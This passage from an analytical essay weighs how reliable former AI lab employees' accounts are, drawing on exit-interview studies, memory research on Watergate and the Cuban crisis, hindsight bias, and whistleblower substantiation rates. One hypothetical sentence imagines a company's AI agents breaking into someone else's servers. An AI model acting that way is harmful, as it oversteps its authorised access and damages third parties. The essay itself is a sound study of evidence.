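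People also hold back most on the subjects they are unhappy about. Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 workers how they felt about 12 aspects of their jobs and how much of that feeling they would express in an exit interview, on a scale from 1 (none of it) to 5 (all of it). Workers who felt good about their immediate supervisor averaged 4.26 on that subject, compared with 3.48 for those who felt bad. The drop was much larger among managers (4.56 to 3.22) than among other staff (3.94 to 3.67). The survey was small and measured only intentions, since nobody was leaving, but managers have more to lose from a bad impression. If the pattern holds at AI companies, a senior executive's polite farewell is weaker evidence of contentment than a junior engineer's.

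People also tend to simplify their reasons for leaving. Leavers in Campion's study had 1.67 reasons each on average, but people usually give only one when a form has a single box or a colleague asks in the corridor. The theory that Tellez tested allows for several causes. In that theory, some people experience a "shock", such as an unexpected job offer or a missed promotion, compare the job with their values and career plans, and then leave. Others leave after a long build-up of dissatisfaction with no single trigger. If people in the second group have to name a reason, they may well pick the last annoying thing that happened.

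The form used in an exit interview can change the reasons it records. In *I love you – goodbye*, Williamson, Harris and Gent analysed 1,572 exit interviews from a New Zealand hotel chain in 2004 and 2005. Leavers ticked a reason on a list while someone from human resources sat with them. Five ticked unhappiness with management style, and another 49 ticked "job dissatisfaction", which may include more complaints about managers. At a separate hotel, where the researchers sorted the reasons themselves, dissatisfaction with management accounted for 18 of 166, or 11 percent. Perhaps that hotel had worse managers, but the list also made it easy for leavers at the chain to avoid criticising theirs by ticking another reason, such as "overseas travel".

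However, Williamson and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Feldman and Klaas in which leavers tended to give their honest reasons if the company kept the answers confidential and reported them only in aggregate, if the supervisor couldn't retaliate with a bad reference, and if the leavers believed the company had acted on earlier complaints.

Most of the research on whether leavers tell the truth is more than 35 years old, and many of the samples are small. Little of it involved people with millions of dollars in equity. The direction of the error is fairly consistent, but the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to AI labs.

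### From private interviews to public letters

People usually understate their criticism in private, but it doesn't follow that public criticism of AI labs is understated too. Former lab staff do face some of the same pressures, since the field is small, they have friends at the company, and many will want to work with it again. But a public letter also has an audience that rewards a serious reason for leaving more than tiredness or a better offer. In the university's files, "personal factors" came up almost four times as often as in the former employees' own answers. Public resignation letters probably err in the other direction, by overstating principle and understating personal reasons. This is an inference, because the studies above concern what people told employers and researchers.

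In a survey by König and colleagues, people who had an exit interview reported complaining less about their former employer, apparently because they felt the company had treated them fairly. Part of the difference may come from who got an interview, which depended on how people had resigned. Either way, two labs with identical safety practices could attract different amounts of public criticism because one treats departing staff better.

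The university data suggest that a lab proves little by replying that a critic never raised the problem in the exit interview. If the 44 people who later blamed their supervisor were right, at least 43 of their files left the complaint out. A file with no complaint was then almost as likely when the person had one as when they didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.98. An interviewer from human resources would presumably hear more complaints than a supervisor's form records, but probably not most of them. A complaint that appears in the interview notes is much stronger evidence, because the person made it when they had good reasons to be polite.

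Companies also make claims about motive, such as OpenAI's disputed reason for dismissing Korbak, Wang and Balesni. An entry in a personnel file would show which reason the company recorded, and its date would show whether the company recorded it before the dispute became public. The entry wouldn't show that this was the only reason or the main one.

### Why a doubtful motive need not sink an observation

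If messages showed that Robinson had planned his departure with a PR firm for months, his claim that he alone decided to speak out would be less credible. But whether to believe his claim about the alarm would still depend on OpenAI's logs, which his reasons for resigning don't affect. Hinton's departure from Google is a real example. He corrected a newspaper's account of why he had left, but the correction made his warning about the technology neither stronger nor weaker.

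Whether former researchers were honest about why they left matters more when a claim rests on their word alone, since someone who misleads people about one thing may mislead them about another. Giving one reason and omitting others is so common among people leaving ordinary jobs that it is almost no evidence about a researcher's honesty, but inventing a reason would count seriously against them.

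### Does a grievance make an account less accurate?

Companies and their supporters often call critics disgruntled, but a grievance may make people say less in private. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, notes that some leavers who feel badly treated think management doesn't deserve to know their true reasons. Giacalone (1988), in *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview*, asked 99 workers to imagine that they had resigned, and told each to feel good or bad about the company and about the personnel manager interviewing them. Bad feelings about the company reduced their willingness to talk on only one of 12 topics, while bad feelings about the personnel manager reduced it on eight. Role-play is weak evidence, and the study measured willingness to talk, not accuracy, but feelings about the interviewer seem to have mattered more than feelings about the employer.

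How much weight to give the claim that a critic is disgruntled also depends on who makes it. In Campion's study, supervisors had a weak tendency (a correlation of 0.20) to regard people who left over supervision as a smaller loss, judging by their performance, how easy they were to replace and whether the supervisor would rehire them. Poor workers may blame their bosses, but bosses may also think poorly of workers they got on badly with. We can't separate these explanations using ratings from the people being criticized.

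Exit-interview research doesn't show whether dismissed or aggrieved staff get more facts wrong, because it mostly leaves out this group, which companies are quickest to distrust. Campion excluded 35 sensitive cases, including some firings, from the survey of former employees. The studies by Tellez and by König and colleagues covered only people who had resigned.

A grievance makes people readier to report both things that happened and things that didn't, and the weight an outsider should give a report depends on the ratio between those two reporting rates. In the earlier invented example, reporting rates of 60 percent for a true claim and 10 percent for a false one meant that a report raised the claim's probability from 20 to 60 percent. If anger raises the rates to 90 and 20 percent, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.5, and a report still raises the probability to about 53 percent. If anger raises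 them to 90 and 45 percent, the ratio is only 2 and the probability rises only to 33 percent. The second case is more plausible for a vague charge about culture than for a dated event in the company's own logs.

If Korbak, Wang or Balesni put a safety concern in writing while they still worked at OpenAI, anger about losing their jobs can't have caused it, although an older quarrel might have.

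## How memory and hindsight change insiders' accounts

Even a former employee with no grievance has to rely on memory, often of meetings held a year or more earlier. Outsiders can rarely check how accurate these memories are, because nobody recorded the meetings. Two American presidents secretly taped their meetings, so researchers can compare what insiders later said with what happened.

### John Dean and the Watergate tapes

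In June 1973, John Dean, Richard Nixon's former White House counsel, told a Senate committee about the Watergate cover-up, which he had helped to run. His main task had been to hide the links between the White House and the men who had broken into the Democratic Party's offices a year earlier. His 245-page statement described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee learned soon afterwards that a tape recorder had been running in Nixon's office.

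Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. The first was on September 15, 1972, just after a grand jury had charged seven men, none of them senior. Dean testified that Nixon began by telling him he had done a good job. He also testified that he warned Nixon the matter might one day unravel. Neither remark is in that part of the transcript. Dean actually predicted that on election day "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". Later in the meeting Nixon did compliment him for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean left that out of his testimony.

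Dean's account was much more accurate for the meeting of March 21, 1973, at which he told Nixon that there was a cancer close to the presidency. He had prepared what he would say as a report, and Neisser assumes that he went over it many times afterwards. Even so, he improved on what he had said, telling the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president himself. The transcript has no such warning. He hardly mentioned what happened after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, joined them.

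Nixon said repeatedly at that meeting that he could raise a million dollars to keep the burglars quiet. Dean remembered this but dated it to March 13, and he said he vividly recalled Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it. The transcript for March 13 contains no such remark.

Dean was right about what mattered most. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the officials Dean named had taken part, several of whom went to prison. The transcripts therefore didn't discredit Dean, although Nixon claimed they did in the foreword he published with them.

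Cross-examination did little to expose the errors. Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words, and Dean admitted at one point that he couldn't recall them. But he soon insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that isn't in the transcript. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made Dean more credible overall. A reporter who keeps asking a former AI researcher for an exact quotation may likewise get an inaccurate one.

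Neisser's study covers one witness, Dean, and only two of dozens of conversations. Neisser also guessed that Dean, who was ambitious and knew how much depended on his testimony, reconstructed more than most people would.

### Robert Kennedy's "Thirteen Days"

In October 1962, a group of advisers called ExComm helped President John F. Kennedy decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, described the meetings in *Thirteen Days*, a memoir published posthumously in 1969. The historian Sheldon Stern was the first person outside ExComm to hear tapes of the meetings. He wrote in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that he had assumed the memoir was basically accurate.

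Stern concluded in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* that Robert Kennedy's account of the crisis made him look far more dovish than he had been. On the first day, Kennedy had wondered aloud whether the United States could find a pretext for war, and mentioned the sinking of the USS *Maine*, which had helped start the Spanish-American War. The dovish portrayal favoured Kennedy, who ran for president in 1968, when much of his party had turned against the war in Vietnam.

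Faulty memory may not explain all of this. Theodore Sorensen, the presidential aide who edited the book, later admitted removing an explicit reference to a secret deal over American missiles in Turkey. A tape can show that an account is wrong, but not whether the author forgot or embellished, or an editor changed the text.

*Thirteen Days* held up worse in the comparison than Dean's testimony did. Open Road Media's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, the publisher's summary of Stern's book, rejects it and the other ExComm memoirs as historical accounts of the meetings. One likely reason for the difference is that Dean, though he flattered himself in the details, was confessing to crimes. His testimony was a *statement against interest*, meaning one that harms the speaker's finances, standing or legal safety, whereas Kennedy's memoir did him no such harm.

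Errors in a memoir also spread to other books. In *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, Stern complained that a celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson had repeated myths he had debunked years before. A reader who read the same story in the memoir and the biography might have thought one confirmed the other.

### Hindsight bias

Dean's imaginary warning to Nixon is an example of *hindsight bias*. People who know that something happened tend to think it was easier to predict than it seemed beforehand (Roese and Vohs, 2012). The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured this bias in experiments he published in 1975.

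In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a short description of an event they knew nothing about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. Some students estimated how likely each outcome was. Others were first told which outcome had occurred, though for most of them this information was false. In one group, students who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Across all the events, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

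Fischhoff then told a new set of students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The gap was still 9.2 points, and it was 8.7 points when students had to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. A former AI lab employee who writes that "management must have seen it coming" is also guessing what other people thought before an event.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the description said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who didn't know who had won rated its relevance 4.28 out of 7, and students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78. Similarly, an email about weak network controls may have been one of dozens of complaints that month, but it will look like an obvious warning once the company's agents have broken into someone else's servers.

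People can also misremember their own forecasts once they know what happened. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various events before Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, 67 percent of students asked after two weeks mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, as did 84 percent of those asked after three to six months. The groups were small and many students dropped out, but the results are still a reason to ask for the original message when a former employee says "I told them it was likely."

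Hindsight bias is real but usually not huge. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of those who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, an effect of roughly the same size, and called it small. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and found a larger effect of 0.60.

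Trying hard to be fair doesn't seem to reduce hindsight bias much. In the 95 studies, attempts to reduce it did not work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

A shift of about ten points is enough to turn "I was a bit worried" into "I was worried", but not to turn a complete surprise into something that everyone knew. When a former employee says that everybody saw an accident coming, a reasonable outsider would conclude that some people were probably concerned, and would want to see what those people wrote at the time.

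Companies have the same hindsight bias when things go well. When OpenAI published its account of GPT-2's release, it already knew that the model had done little harm. Brundage called the account a rewriting of history. He may be right, but people who sincerely believed the account could also have written it.

### Revising one's own past views

People also misremember what they used to think. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a 1973 experiment in which high-school students discussed bussing children to achieve racial integration. Everyone in a group held the same view, except for one person the researchers had planted to argue the opposite. The students tended to move towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new views than to what they had said at the start.

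The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people often can't retrieve an old opinion directly, so they start from their current one and infer the old one by asking whether they are likely to have changed. Because most people assume their opinions are fairly stable, he argued, they underestimate how much they have changed.

Wolfe and Williams tested how well students remembered their earlier beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Weeks after first stating their views, the students read a one-sided article. The Journalist's Resource reports that in the second of two experiments, students' recollections were again closer to their new beliefs than to their original ones. On average, students remembered less than half of the change in their beliefs.

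Memories of feelings fade in the same way. Some American voters who were angry with Ross Perot for dropping out of the 1992 presidential race, but voted for him after he returned, later remembered less anger than they had reported at the time. A former employee who has made peace with a lab will probably play down old complaints too, so a friendly account needs the same caution as a hostile one.

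These findings make it harder to learn from a change of mind such as Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in OpenAI, because people are bad at remembering this sort of change. Someone who now distrusts a lab may sincerely say "I had doubts from the start" even if they had none. Ross's theory also allows for the opposite error, in which people who expect to have changed exaggerate the difference. A resignation letter about lost faith can encourage this, because it presupposes that the writer once had faith. Old messages and posts are much better evidence of what someone used to think. Kokotajlo had published forecasts before he joined OpenAI, so anyone can check at least some of his earlier views.

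### Merging repeated events

Dean's scene with the rolling chair probably has another cause. Nixon kept bringing up money on March 21, and Neisser quotes six of the remarks. Neisser proposed that Dean had combined repeated events into what felt like a memory of a single one, and called such memories "repisodic". He compared them to the results of a 1970 experiment by Posner and Keele, in which people who saw a series of similar dot patterns forgot the individual patterns but "remembered" the typical one, which they had never seen. Neisser did not estimate how often this happens in testimony, and he couldn't have done so from a single witness.

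Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. A safety researcher who hears "we'll fix it after launch" at ten meetings may later remember hearing it at one, from a particular manager on a particular date. The company checks its calendar and truthfully replies that the manager was abroad that day. This disproves the remembered scene, as the March 13 transcript disproved Dean's, but it doesn't show that nobody said it at the other nine meetings.

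Critics can take only limited comfort from this, because someone who has decided that a company is reckless can also construct a typical scene out of a general impression, and it would feel just as vivid. The tapes and the trials confirmed that Dean was right about the pattern even though he got details wrong. Without evidence of that kind, saying that an account is wrong in its details but right about the pattern only excuses its errors.

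| Part of an account | What damages it most | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Merging of repeated events | Dean moved Nixon's remarks about the million dollars by eight days |
| Exact words | Merging, and repeating an earlier version of the story | Dean insisted that he had said "contained" |
| The speaker's own role | Revision of past attitudes, helped by vanity | Robert Kennedy was less dovish in the meetings than in his memoir |
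| What was foreseeable | Hindsight bias | Dean remembered warning that the cover-up might unravel |

In his claim about the training run, Robinson is probably right that an alarm went off and that someone stopped the run much later, especially if people at OpenAI discussed it afterwards. The interval of two and a half hours is easier to misremember, unless he took it from a log or an incident report. If the logs showed 90 minutes, that would be a reason to correct the number but not to dismiss the claim.

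### Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes

A *contemporaneous record* is a note, message or document made at the time of the event it describes. It avoids many of these problems because the author didn't yet know how things would turn out, and the wording doesn't change each time the author retells the story.

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on two sets of documents from inside OpenAI. One was memos that Sutskever compiled in 2023, the year the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him within about a week. The other, Tech Brew reported, was more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while working there. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic, a competitor. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description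 of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

The memos are very good evidence of what Sutskever thought in 2023 because they date from that year and can't have changed in anyone's memory. Fortune (2025) had already relayed a report by the journalist Karen Hao that he told people in 2023 he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", but somebody could have misremembered that quotation. The memos also help in interpreting his warm farewell of May 2024, which on its own might suggest that he had never seriously doubted the company's leadership.

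The memos are weaker evidence about the incidents they describe. A message from the day of an incident is a contemporaneous record, but a paragraph Sutskever wrote months later relies on his memory, and by then he already distrusted Altman. Readers therefore need to know both when each event happened and when it was written down. Some of the material was also second-hand, since Sutskever testified in *Musk v. Altman* that he had received screenshots from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If Murati's account of an incident in those screenshots matches the memo's, the two count as one source.

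Amodei took his notes before Anthropic existed and before anyone knew that the board would dismiss Altman, so neither event can have influenced what he wrote. Rivalry could still have affected which pages reached reporters. The notes should also be more reliable than memory about dates, who was present and roughly what people said, because a remark written down the same evening has had only a few hours to change, compared with nine months in Dean's case.

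Even notes made at the time are less reliable than a recording. If Dean had kept a diary, his entry for September 15 would have got the date right and would probably have recorded that Nixon knew about the cover-up. But it might also have said that Nixon was delighted with him, because that was what Dean had wanted to hear.

The larger problem is that notes like Amodei's are selective, so they can be strong evidence that an incident happened but little evidence of how typical it was. If he took notes throughout his four or five years at OpenAI, 200 pages come to about a page a week. People tend to write down the meetings that bother them, and a file of alleged deceptions is even less likely to include the promises that Altman kept. Twenty broken promises would be damning if Altman had made 25 and much less so if he had made 500, but a list of only the broken ones doesn't show how many he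 made.

Someone who keeps notes because they expect a dispute has good reason to get dates and wording right, since the other side will check them, but no reason to record anything that helps the other side. Notes the writer never meant to show anyone are less likely to be one-sided in this way, though they can be angrier.

If Altman says only that he doesn't recall a remark recorded in someone's notes of a meeting, that barely counts against the notes, because people forget even important meetings. John Dean forgot most of what happened in the second half of a meeting with President Nixon. If Altman gives a different version of the remark, readers should usually trust the notes over his memory on when he said it and who was there, and, by a smaller margin, on the wording. The note-taker has no special authority on what he meant. A calendar entry, a follow-up email or a third person's notes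 would help much more than either person's confidence.

Readers should also distinguish the documents from the interviews in the same article. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow as saying that he and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people. Those who described the events of 2023 were remembering them after years of press coverage and arguments with colleagues, and they all knew the outcome. A memo can confirm part of what they said, but it doesn't make the rest more precise.

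Editors can introduce errors even when the record is perfect. According to History News Network, the historian Stanley Kutler's edition of Nixon's tapes placed part of a morning conversation directly after a telephone call from that evening. Critics argued that the edit made John Dean look less involved in the Watergate cover-up than he was. Whatever the reason for the splice, other people could find it because they had access to the original recordings. A quotation from a memo or notebook is likewise much more useful when readers can see the whole page and its date.

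## How often whistleblowers' claims are confirmed in other fields

Most former AI lab staff have no notes like Amodei's to show, so outsiders judging their claims can reasonably start with how often similar claims are confirmed. Nobody has investigated enough claims about AI labs to give a dependable figure, but employers and regulators in other fields have investigated staff complaints for decades, and many publish the results.

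The usual measure is the *substantiation rate*, the share of investigated reports that investigators find correct or partly correct. Published figures run from under 10 percent to almost 90 percent. Whistleblowers' honesty is unlikely to vary that much between fields, so most of the spread probably comes from which reports people count and who judges them.

### How the rate is calculated

Suppose that 100 employees report misconduct. Investigators confirm 30 of the reports at least in part, conclude that 38 are wrong, and give up on 32 that contain too little information. The confirmation rate is 44 percent (30 ÷ 68) without the 32 unresolved reports and 30 percent with them. If 12 of the 30 confirmed reports were only partly correct, a stricter investigator who counted those as wrong and left out the unresolved reports would get 26 percent (18 ÷ 68).

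The published substantiation rate also depends on the standard of proof. Suppose half of all reports are true, and investigators find enough proof for 60 percent of the true ones and wrongly uphold 5 percent of the false ones. They will substantiate 32.5 percent of all reports (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05), even though 50 percent are true. A tougher standard would lower the published rate even if employees' reports were just as accurate.

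Many reports never reach an investigator, because an official screens them out or the employee withdraws them. Strict screening usually raises the confirmation rate among the remaining reports, since officials forward the ones that look strongest.

### What employers find when they investigate themselves

The largest collection of results comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for handling staff complaints. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44 percent of the allegations it reached a verdict on. Partly correct reports count as substantiated, and reports with too little information are excluded.

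Confirmation rates varied widely around the median. Half of the organisations had rates between 28 and 62 percent, a tenth were below 8 percent, and another tenth were above 83 percent. Differences in staff honesty alone can hardly explain a tenfold gap, so the firms must also differ in what people report, how managers investigate, or both.

Substantiation rates varied widely by subject. Employers substantiated 83 percent of reports about an imminent threat to people, animals or property, 69 percent of those about product quality and safety, and 64 percent of those about workplace health and safety. They substantiated 32 percent of reports about discrimination and 16 percent of those about retaliation against people who had complained.

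These percentages pool all the reports on a subject, whereas the 44 percent is a median across firms, which counts a firm with ten reports as much as one with ten thousand. Weighting each subject's rate by its share of reports gives a pooled rate of roughly 52 percent across all subjects. Reports about product safety are therefore confirmed more often than average, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 44 percent suggests. Their rate is also not fixed at 69 percent, since it was only 46 percent in 2022.

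The gap in confirmation rates between product safety and retaliation claims fits the distinction between observation claims and motive claims. An inspector can examine a faulty part, but confirming retaliation means showing that a manager punished someone *because* they had complained, and the manager can nearly always offer another reason. Employers also have more to lose by confirming retaliation, since the employee could use the finding in court. NAVEX's data can't show how much of the gap comes from weak evidence and how much from employers protecting themselves.

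Named reports were confirmed more often than anonymous ones, with median rates of 50 and 34 percent, so their odds of confirmation were roughly twice as high. People who give their names may take more care, and investigators can also go back to them with questions. At the median organisation, only 31 percent of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. For the same reasons, the six anonymous signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter deserve somewhat less weight than the seven named ones, though a letter about general policy depends less on its signatories' credibility.

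All these verdicts come from the employer. *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, a Seattle Times analysis by Malone, describes the case of Sam Mohawk, a Boeing quality inspector who alleged in 2024 that the company was losing track of substandard parts on its 737 MAX line. According to his lawyer, Boeing passed the complaint to the managers he was complaining about. Boeing investigated twice and concluded that none of his concerns affected aircraft safety, but it also called his disclosure useful. A company could honestly record that outcome as either "partly correct" or "inaccurate".

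Letting employers investigate reports about themselves doesn't always lower the confirmation rate. An employer has little reason to reject a report that a warehouse worker is stealing or that a batch of food is bad, and such cases probably make the overall rate higher than the rate for complaints about senior managers. Accounts by former AI lab staff are more like complaints about senior managers, since they mostly criticise the leadership.

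### What outside investigators find

Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants, where an outside body checks workers' claims. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and other users of radioactive material, received 261 allegations in 2024. Its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* puts the share substantiated that year at 18 percent for reactors and 39 percent for "materials" licensees, a group that includes fuel plants, hospitals and firms that use radioactive gauges. The averages for the five years to 2024 were 22 and 47 percent. Some concerns from 2024 were still open, so that year's figures may change.

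Those averages count concerns, and one allegation typically contains one to three of them. The commission's site-by-site list, *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, instead counts an allegation as substantiated if at least one concern in it is. An allegation with three concerns, one of them substantiated, would score 33 percent by the first method and 100 percent by the second. Readers can easily apply the second method to a resignation essay, treating all of it as confirmed once one claim checks out.

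Licensed companies reported 48 percent of the 2024 concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking, so not every concern comes from a whistleblower. The largest category was discrimination against workers who had raised safety issues. By April 2025 the commission had not substantiated any of the 2024 discrimination complaints, but most of those that warranted an investigation were still open. Of those that had met the threshold for investigation and were closed, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew after an offer of mediation or an investigation, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from these withdrawals about whether the complaints were true.

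The commission did confirm one complaint that resembles a complaint about a lab's safety culture. Workers alleged a "chilled work environment" in the operations department of the Saint Lucie plant in Florida. The commission uses this term when several people, or a whole group, believe that the company discourages or suppresses safety concerns. Investigators can find out whether staff believe this by interviewing them, but Robinson's charge that OpenAI's "culture is broken" isn't defined as specifically.

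The figure is much lower in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has received 728 complaints about aircraft safety since 2020, and Malone found that only 8.5 percent, or about 62, led to a finding that someone had violated a rule. The FAA dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding, for example because they had too little information or repeated an allegation already under investigation. Among the rest, the rate was about 14 percent. The agency disputed parts of the analysis and said it investigates more complaints than Malone claimed, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*. The newest whistleblower report among the FAA's *Reports to Congress* is for 2023, so data from later years can't yet resolve the dispute.

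A report can also be true without leading to a finding of a violation, as when a mechanic describes a dangerous shortcut that no rule forbids. AI labs have far fewer binding safety rules to break, so a regulator that counted only violations would probably report a very low rate of confirmed claims whatever the labs were doing.

The US Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures from federal employees. It closes most of them itself and refers a few to the head of the accused agency, who must investigate and report back. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 2,535 new disclosures and 23 referrals. That year, agencies substantiated 30 of 47 disclosures at least in part, or 64 percent. Over the four years from 2022, they substantiated 153 of 233, or 66 percent.

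The ratio of the 30 to the 2,535, 1.2 percent, means very little because many of the 30 had arrived in earlier years and agency heads did not investigate most of the 2,535. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, by the government accountability campaign group POGO, criticises the office for referring so few disclosures (27, by its count). If the office is turning away good disclosures, the 64 percent applies only to a small and unusually strong group.

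Older figures from one field show how much this kind of screening can raise the share of claims that are confirmed. Between 2007 and 2012, the office received 178 disclosures from the FAA's own employees, many about air traffic controllers. It referred 44 for investigation, and Insurance Journal (2012) reported that all but five of those (89 percent) were substantiated. This rate is about ten times the 8.5 percent mainly because it covers only disclosures that an official had already selected, while the 8.5 percent covers every complaint received. FAA employees may also know more than the average airline mechanic, but they are unlikely to be right ten times as often.

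Even after a referral, the accused agency investigates itself. An FAA medical officer alleged that understaffing had delayed reviews of pilots' medical certificates. The FAA called the allegations unsubstantiated, though it increased its medical officers from 52 to 78. AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes* reports that the Office of Special Counsel disagreed with the FAA's conclusion. In its statement, *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns* (2026), the office said that the disclosure had revealed significant delays. A table of substantiation rates would record only one of these opposite conclusions.

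### Why an award rate is not a truth rate

Some governments pay whistleblowers, and people sometimes use the share who get paid as a measure of how many were right. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 and paid more than $60 million to 48 people, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. That is about one person paid for every 560 tips.

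To earn an award, a tip must meet several conditions unrelated to whether it is true. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the information must be original and lead to a successful enforcement action with penalties above $1 million. An accountant who correctly reports a fraud gets no award if the penalty is only $900,000 or if the SEC already had the evidence. Cases also take years, so most of the 48 people probably sent their tips long before 2025.

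The number of tips the SEC receives is a poor denominator for its award rate. Two people submitted about 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* Everyone else submitted about 11,000. Excluding those two people more than doubles that year's award rate. A forecaster who counts critical posts about an AI lab could make the same mistake if a handful of former employees wrote most of them.

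The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep part of any money recovered. The government can join the suit or leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,297 new whistleblower suits that year, a record. Suits can succeed without the government, so its refusal to join doesn't necessarily mean it thinks a claim is false. The TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by a group that supports such suits, reports that $2.29 billion of the $5.34 billion from whistleblower cases came from suits the government had declined to join.

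Those sums don't give a success rate either, because a few large cases can account for most of the money. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* warns that the year's total includes judgments still on appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Even a count of successful suits would include some weak claims that companies settled to avoid the cost of a trial.

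### Whether allegations predict later trouble

Whistleblowers' claims can also be judged by what later happens to the companies they accuse, rather than by official findings. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, studied American companies that employees had accused of financial misconduct. The companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.8 percent relative to the market in the five days around the news. Compared with similar firms, the accused companies were later more likely to correct their published accounts and face shareholder lawsuits, and they performed worse.

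The corrected accounts are the best evidence, because a company that restates its profits admits the old figures were wrong. The lawsuits are weaker evidence, since shareholders may have sued because they read the allegation in a newspaper. We also can't tell from the study what share of the allegations were true. If a third of the accused firms had real problems and only a tenth of the other firms did, the accused group would look much worse on average even though most of the accusations were mistaken.

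Frequent complaints inside a company, by contrast, seem to be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied NAVEX's records of internal reports at American public companies. Firms whose employees used the internal system more had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits in later years, and paid less for them. Probably either the system let managers fix problems early, or employees were more willing to use it at well-run firms. A lab with many internal safety complaints may therefore be handling safety better than a lab with none.

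The two studies suggest that outsiders should consider whether a complaint was made internally or publicly. Employees who go public have often complained internally first without success, and that failure is some evidence about the company. But both studies are about ordinary corporate misconduct, where auditors and courts eventually produce an answer. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence can't be checked and corrected in the way that a company's reported profits can.

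Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with alleged frauds rather than whistleblowers' claims. They studied 216 cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Employees had exposed 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). In health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

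This is good evidence that insiders find things official watchdogs miss, and that money leads more of them to come forward. It doesn't show how often insiders are wrong, because the researchers chose cases of serious fraud and tried to exclude frivolous cases. Employees did not expose 83 percent of these frauds, which is another reason to treat a lab's lack of public critics as weak evidence about its safety practices.

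### Why famous whistleblowers give no base rate

Famous cases have the same flaw in a more extreme form. Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chairman about its accounting in August 2001, and people remember her because Enron went bankrupt that December. Hardly anyone outside the company would know her name if the accounts had been sound.

Suppose 1,000 employees raise an alarm and 200 of them are right. Twenty of those 200 become famous after a disaster, and one of the 800 who were wrong becomes famous too. Someone who knew only the famous cases would conclude that whistleblowers are right about 95 percent of the time (20 out of 21), when the true figure is 20 percent.

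Whistleblowers can also become famous because of events that have no bearing on whether their claims are accurate. John Barnett and Josh Dean, who had complained about quality at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, became widely known in 2024 after they died 52 days apart. A list of notorious cranks would be just as misleading, because it would understate how often whistleblowers are right.

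### Which comparison fits AI labs best

| Claims | Who decides | What the rate measures | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
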